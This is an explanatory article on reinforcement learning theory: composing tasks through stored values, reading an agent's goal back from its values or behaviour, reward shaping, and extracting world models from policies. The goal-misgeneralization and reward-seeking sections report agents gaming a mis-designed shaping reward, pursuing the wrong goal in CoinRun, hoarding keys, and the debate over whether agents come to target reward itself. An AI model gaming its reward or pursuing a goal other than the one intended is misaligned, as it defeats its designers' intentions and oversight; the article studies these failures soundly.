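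The same method works for "either task". The higher of the two values at cell 0 is −1, which is correct because A and C are both acceptable and one step away.

### A value for each target

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve the problem by storing a separate value for each target, including targets the current task rejects. Suppose stopping on an accepted target gives a reward of 0 and stopping on a rejected one gives −100. The table shows how the values for each target combine at cell 0.

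| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trip if the first move is left | −1 | −7 | −3 |
| Cost of the trip if the first move is right | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| Reward for stopping there, task 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Reward for stopping there, task 2 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower value for both tasks, left | −101 | −7 | −103 |
| Lower value for both tasks, right | −103 | −5 | −101 |

The agent now takes the highest number in the last two rows, which is −5, and goes right. This happens only if the penalty for stopping on a rejected target is large enough. If the penalty were only 3, going to A would be worth −4, and the agent would be right to prefer A to B under those rewards.

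The general result rests on splitting each value into two parts:

Q̄(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r(g)

The value of taking action a to reach target g is G + r(g), where G is the reward the agent collects on the best route to g after starting with a, and r(g) is the reward for ending there. Only r(g) depends on the task, so the lower of two tasks' values is G plus the lower of their final rewards, which is exactly the value for "both tasks". Likewise, the higher value is the value for "either task". For "not this task", the agent adds the values for a task that accepts every target and one that accepts none, then subtracts the values for the original task, which swaps the accepted and rejected targets.

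The split holds only if the agent goes to g when it calculates the value for g. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ensure this during training by giving a very large penalty for ending at any other target. They prove that the combined values are then optimal, so an agent can solve a new combination without further learning.

The proof assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, that rewards differ between tasks only at the targets, and that rewards are not discounted. For the tasks to obey all the usual laws of logic, the final reward must also take only two values, one for accepted targets and one for rejected ones.

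The first experiment used a grid with four rooms and a target in each. The agent learned two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. From these it could solve all 16 combinations, including "top or left but not both". In a larger version with 40 targets, it needed to learn 7 tasks, while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40. Learning values for every target took more experience per task, but less in total once there were enough tasks.

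They also trained a neural network on images from a video game in which the agent collects coloured shapes. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, it needed no more training to collect blue squares, or to collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that even these base tasks are unnecessary. The values for a target depend only on whether the task accepts it, so the agent needs just two sets of values, one for a task that accepts every target and one for a task that accepts none. To combine tasks, the agent works out which targets the combined task accepts and looks up the values for each. In the corridor, task 1 accepts {A, B} and task 2 accepts {B, C}, so their overlap is {B}.

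In experiments with up to 16 rooms, this method was faster than combining values and, with enough training, performed as well. It works because the logic operates on a list of wanted targets, which the agent keeps separate from how hard they are to reach, whereas an ordinary value function merges the two.

### Combining tasks when outcomes are random

The method fails when outcomes are random, because an action may be good for a set of targets without being best for any one of them. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this using an example with just two targets, A and B. One action always leads to A and carries a penalty of 0.5, and another does the same for B. A third carries a penalty of only 0.125 but leads to A or B with equal probability. Reaching an accepted target gives a reward of 1.

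If the task accepts only A, the certain route to A is best, with a value of 0.5 against 0.375 for the gamble. If the task accepts either A or B, the gamble can't fail and is worth 0.875. But an agent with a separate value for each target evaluates the gamble for A alone and for B alone. In each case, the gamble ends at the wrong target half the time and brings the large penalty, so the agent takes one of the certain routes and gets 0.5.

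With n targets, the same construction gives each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets its own best action. For 16 targets, that is 65,535 different best actions in a single state, so no small collection of stored values can cover them all. An agent that keeps a map and its current set of targets can still calculate the best action.

The damage can be small in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent slip in a random direction in their four rooms, and the combined values still gave optimal or near-optimal policies. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested slip probabilities of up to 50 per cent with 16 targets. Both methods stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became more frequent. The original method declined more sharply, perhaps because errors in learned values build up when the agent combines them repeatedly.

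## Can an agent's goal be read back from its values?

Finding an agent's goal requires reasoning backwards from its values or behaviour. This takes one subtraction given exact action values and a map of the environment. Many goals fit equally well when less information is available. A trained agent also may not act on its values at all.

### Subtracting the future

Rearranging the Bellman equation for action values gives the reward:

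r(s,a,g) = Q\*(s,a,g) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,a′,g), taking the maximum over a′

If a run in the corridor ends at the target, anyone who knows the transitions already knows where the target is. To test whether the values reveal the target, suppose instead that the run continues after arrival, that the agent can also stay where it is, and that each step earns 0 if it starts on the target and −1 otherwise. These changes leave V\* unchanged.

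With the target at 3, moving right from cell 0 has value −3 and leads to a cell worth −2, so its reward is −3 − (−2) = −1. Moving left has value −5 and leads to a cell worth −4, so its reward is also −1. At cell 3, moving right has value −1 and leads to a cell worth −1, so the reward is 0. Only cell 3 gives a reward of 0, which identifies it as the target.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that exact action values and a map determine the expected reward of every action, leaving open only how that reward depends on the outcome. For example, suppose a lever leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 10 for red and 0 for blue gives the same action values as a reward of 5 for either. This makes no difference until someone rebuilds the lever so that it always leads to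 the red room. If the first reward is the true one, pulling the lever then earns 10, but an observer who had assumed the second would expect 5.

An observer can't do the subtraction without the map, because a value of −3 could be a reward of −3 with nothing after it, or a reward of −1 followed by a state worth −2. An observer who believes the corridor's two buttons are swapped would subtract the wrong neighbour's value and conclude that at cell 0 the right button earns +1 and the left one −3. With discounting, any map, even a wrong one, yields a reward function that reproduces the action values exactly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the values.

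State values are less informative, since two goals that reward actions differently can share the same V\* even when the observer knows the map. But if all actions in a state earn the same reward, the observer can find the best action from V\* and the map, and then subtract as before. At cell 0, the reward is −3 − (−2) = −1.

### Different rewards, same best actions

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, for example for getting closer to a target. This is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds

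γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. With discounting, what remains is −Φ(s) for the starting state, whatever the agent does. Every action value in s changes by the same amount, and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The table shows two potentials in the corridor with the target at 3. (Without discounting, the potential has to be zero at the target for the same formula to hold.)

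| Potential Φ(s) | Reward for right at 0 | Reward for left at 0 | V\*(−1) | V\*(0) | V\*(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| −\|s − 3\| | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| \|s + 3\| − \|s − 3\| − 6 | +1 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In every row, moving right is better than moving left by a margin of 2. In the second row, V\* is 0 everywhere, so the target can't be read from it. In the third, V\* is highest at cell −3, at the opposite end of the corridor from the target, because an agent there still has six steps to take, each earning +1. Looking for the highest value would therefore not locate the goal.

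Ng and colleagues also prove that no other change is safe in every environment, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Suppose each step earns −1, and a designer adds 3 for each step towards the target but subtracts nothing for steps away from it. An agent that steps back and forth earns 3 − 1 − 1 = +1 per round trip, so it does best by never arriving. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential.

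Watching an agent learn may not reveal whether it received shaping rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent that receives these rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its initial action values. For a broad class of policies, the two agents behave identically.

### What behaviour reveals

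An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can try *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from the agent's actions and a map of its environment. Skalse and colleagues worked out how ambiguous the reward function remains under different kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data.

| What the observer knows, besides the map | What stays open about the rewards |
|---|---|
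| Q\* | How each action's reward depends on the outcome |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | The same, and any potential |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The optimal actions in the states an optimal agent visits | The same, and much of the reward in other states |

The noisy agent in the second row chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*), so it favours actions with higher values, and β sets how reliably it does so. With β = 1, it moves the correct way in the corridor 88 per cent of the time, and from those odds an observer can calculate that the correct move's Q\* is 2 higher than the wrong move's. A perfect agent would move the correct way every time, whether the difference was 2 or 0.02. Occasional errors therefore reveal the size of the difference, but only if the observer knows what produces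 them. Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations rarely fit such models exactly.

The remaining ambiguity about the reward function is often harmless. Any reward function that fits all the optimal actions yields those same actions, so an observer who only wants to copy the agent in the same environment can use any of these functions. The choice matters when the environment changes, as in the lever example.

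### The doorway problem

An agent can value a state highly purely as a means to what comes after it. Suppose an agent earns 10 for entering a treasure room, which ends the run, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. The doorway to that room is worth 10 and the cell before it is worth 9. The doorway has the highest value of any state, but the reward for arriving there is the cell's value minus the discounted value of the doorway, which is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

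If someone bricks up the door, an agent that no longer learns pushes against the bricks forever, and an observer might well conclude that it wanted to be in the doorway. Now suppose the agent keeps learning, and that taking a longer route to the treasure is worth 5 from the doorway. Each failed push earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was, so if the agent fully replaces its old estimate each time, the value of pushing falls by 10 per cent per push. After seven pushes it has fallen from 10 to 4.78, and the agent takes the longer route.

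*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the outcome can be when someone mistakes such values for rewards. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, where it earns 0. From there it can reach a means state, where it earns −1 per step, and then an end state, where it earns a large reward M and returns to the waiting state.

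If M = 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that goes through the means to the end earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. If a designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of +1, passing through appears to earn 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

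Such mixtures can arise when an algorithm learns rewards from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method asks people to compare short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the reward within each one. Suppose people also consider where each stretch leads. Two single moves from the same state then differ only in the value of the state they lead to, and the method records this difference as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons of this kind, the method learns the person's value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Longer stretches give a mixture of the two.

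### What trained agents turned out to pursue

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

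Training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the coin was at the end of every training level, so heading for the end earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced how often the agent went to the end without getting the coin.

The agent had an actor and a critic, so Langosco and colleagues could check whether the two had learned the same goal. They compared the critic's values for 950 images with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

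The critic's values therefore peaked at the wall and the actor moved right, while the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin. The peak at the wall is weak evidence of a goal, because in training that position was one step from a reward, like the doorway. The critic's values also did not depend on the coin, which is better evidence that it had not learned what the reward was for.

Another experiment produced an agent that treated a means as an end. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

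Researchers have since looked for training methods that avoid this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training for the smallest worst-case *regret*. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. If levels that separate the coin from the wall are rare, an agent that fails them loses little on average, but its worst-case regret is large. The paper proves that an agent can still learn the wrong goal when approximately trained on average reward, but not when approximately trained on worst-case regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

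### Are an agent's values its goals?

Some researchers think that a trained agent's values are, in effect, what it wants. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post on an AI alignment forum, proposes that people's preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain that estimates future reward. The critic rates the imagined outcome of a plan, and the rating determines whether the person goes ahead. If artificial agents work this way, engineers could inspect and edit their goals through the critic. Steve Byrnes takes a similar view in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He counts an agent's motivation as correctly learned if its values for imagined plans match the rewards those plans would bring.

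A commenter on the post objected that most people don't want to try heroin, even though their critics would rate it highly if they did, and argued that this preference is stored in the actor. The post's author replied that the critic also rates the withdrawal and ruin that people foresee, and that the critic trained the actor, so it still controls the actor apart from "generalization errors". In CoinRun, such an error determined where the agent went.

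On the opposing view, values and rewards are tools for training, and the trained agent may care about something else. Alex Turner argued this for rewards in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about agents that learn a policy directly, without a model of the world. In these agents, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button, since training never strengthened thoughts about it.

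The argument also applies to critics. In the CoinRun agent, the critic influenced the actor only during training, so deleting the critic afterwards would not change the agent's behaviour.

In reply to Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if an agent understands the world well, aiming for reward will tend to earn more reward than aiming to complete the task, so training should favour aiming for reward over time. Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may coincide in the agent's early experience, so the agent may come to want the task done and later avoid situations that would teach it to want the reward. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if the reward always differs slightly from the task, because aiming for the reward would then keep a small advantage. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum question, cites the writer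 gwern's view that reward really is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what a reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how agents choose their actions. If an agent compares the values of possible next states, as in a one-step search, changing the values changes what it does, so it makes sense to look for its goal in those values. If a separate actor chooses the actions, the value function, or critic, shows at most what the actor was trained towards. The actor may also plan rather than act only from habit. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hou, Bush and others on signs of planning inside agents trained without an explicit model.

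### Reading the map instead of the goal

Richens and colleagues start from an agent's policy and its known goals and recover a model of the environment. In planning, a goal and a model are used to find a policy, while in inverse reinforcement learning, a policy and a model are used to try to infer the goal.

In the corridor, an observer can also work out where a button leads from its values for several known goals. Suppose the observer doesn't know where the right button leads from cell 0, but knows that every button leads to a fixed cell and that each step earns −1. When the target is cell 3, pressing the button has value −3, so the next cell has value −2 and must be cell 1 or cell 5. When the target is cell 10, pressing it has value −10, so the next cell has value −9 and must be cell 1 or cell 19. Only cell 1 fits both targets, so the button leads there.

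Richens and colleagues need only the agent's actions. Their agent accepts goals made up of up to n steps in sequence, including choices between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query this agent's policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

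The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. One goal is met if the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls, the other if it opens more than k times, and the agent's first action shows which it has picked. If a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the lever opens the door about 70 per cent of the time.

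An optimal agent with n = 51 reveals a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. An agent with n = 5,001 that succeeds only 1 per cent as often as the best possible agent reveals it just as precisely, because long tasks are so demanding that even rare success requires accurate knowledge. The relative error can be larger for unlikely transitions. If the probability is 0.001, the error from an optimal agent with n = 51 can be six times the probability itself.

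The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment is finite, has transitions that never change, and makes every state reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Real agents aren't equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses goals that isolate one transition to find which parts of a world model a given agent's skills guarantee.

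Nothing comparable is possible for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a map, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that a policy can count as containing one. The method also doesn't uncover a hidden goal, since the observer supplies every goal in the queries. But it could provide the map that inverse reinforcement learning needs. An observer could extract the map while the agent pursues known goals, then use the map to narrow down the agent's goal when nobody has assigned it one.
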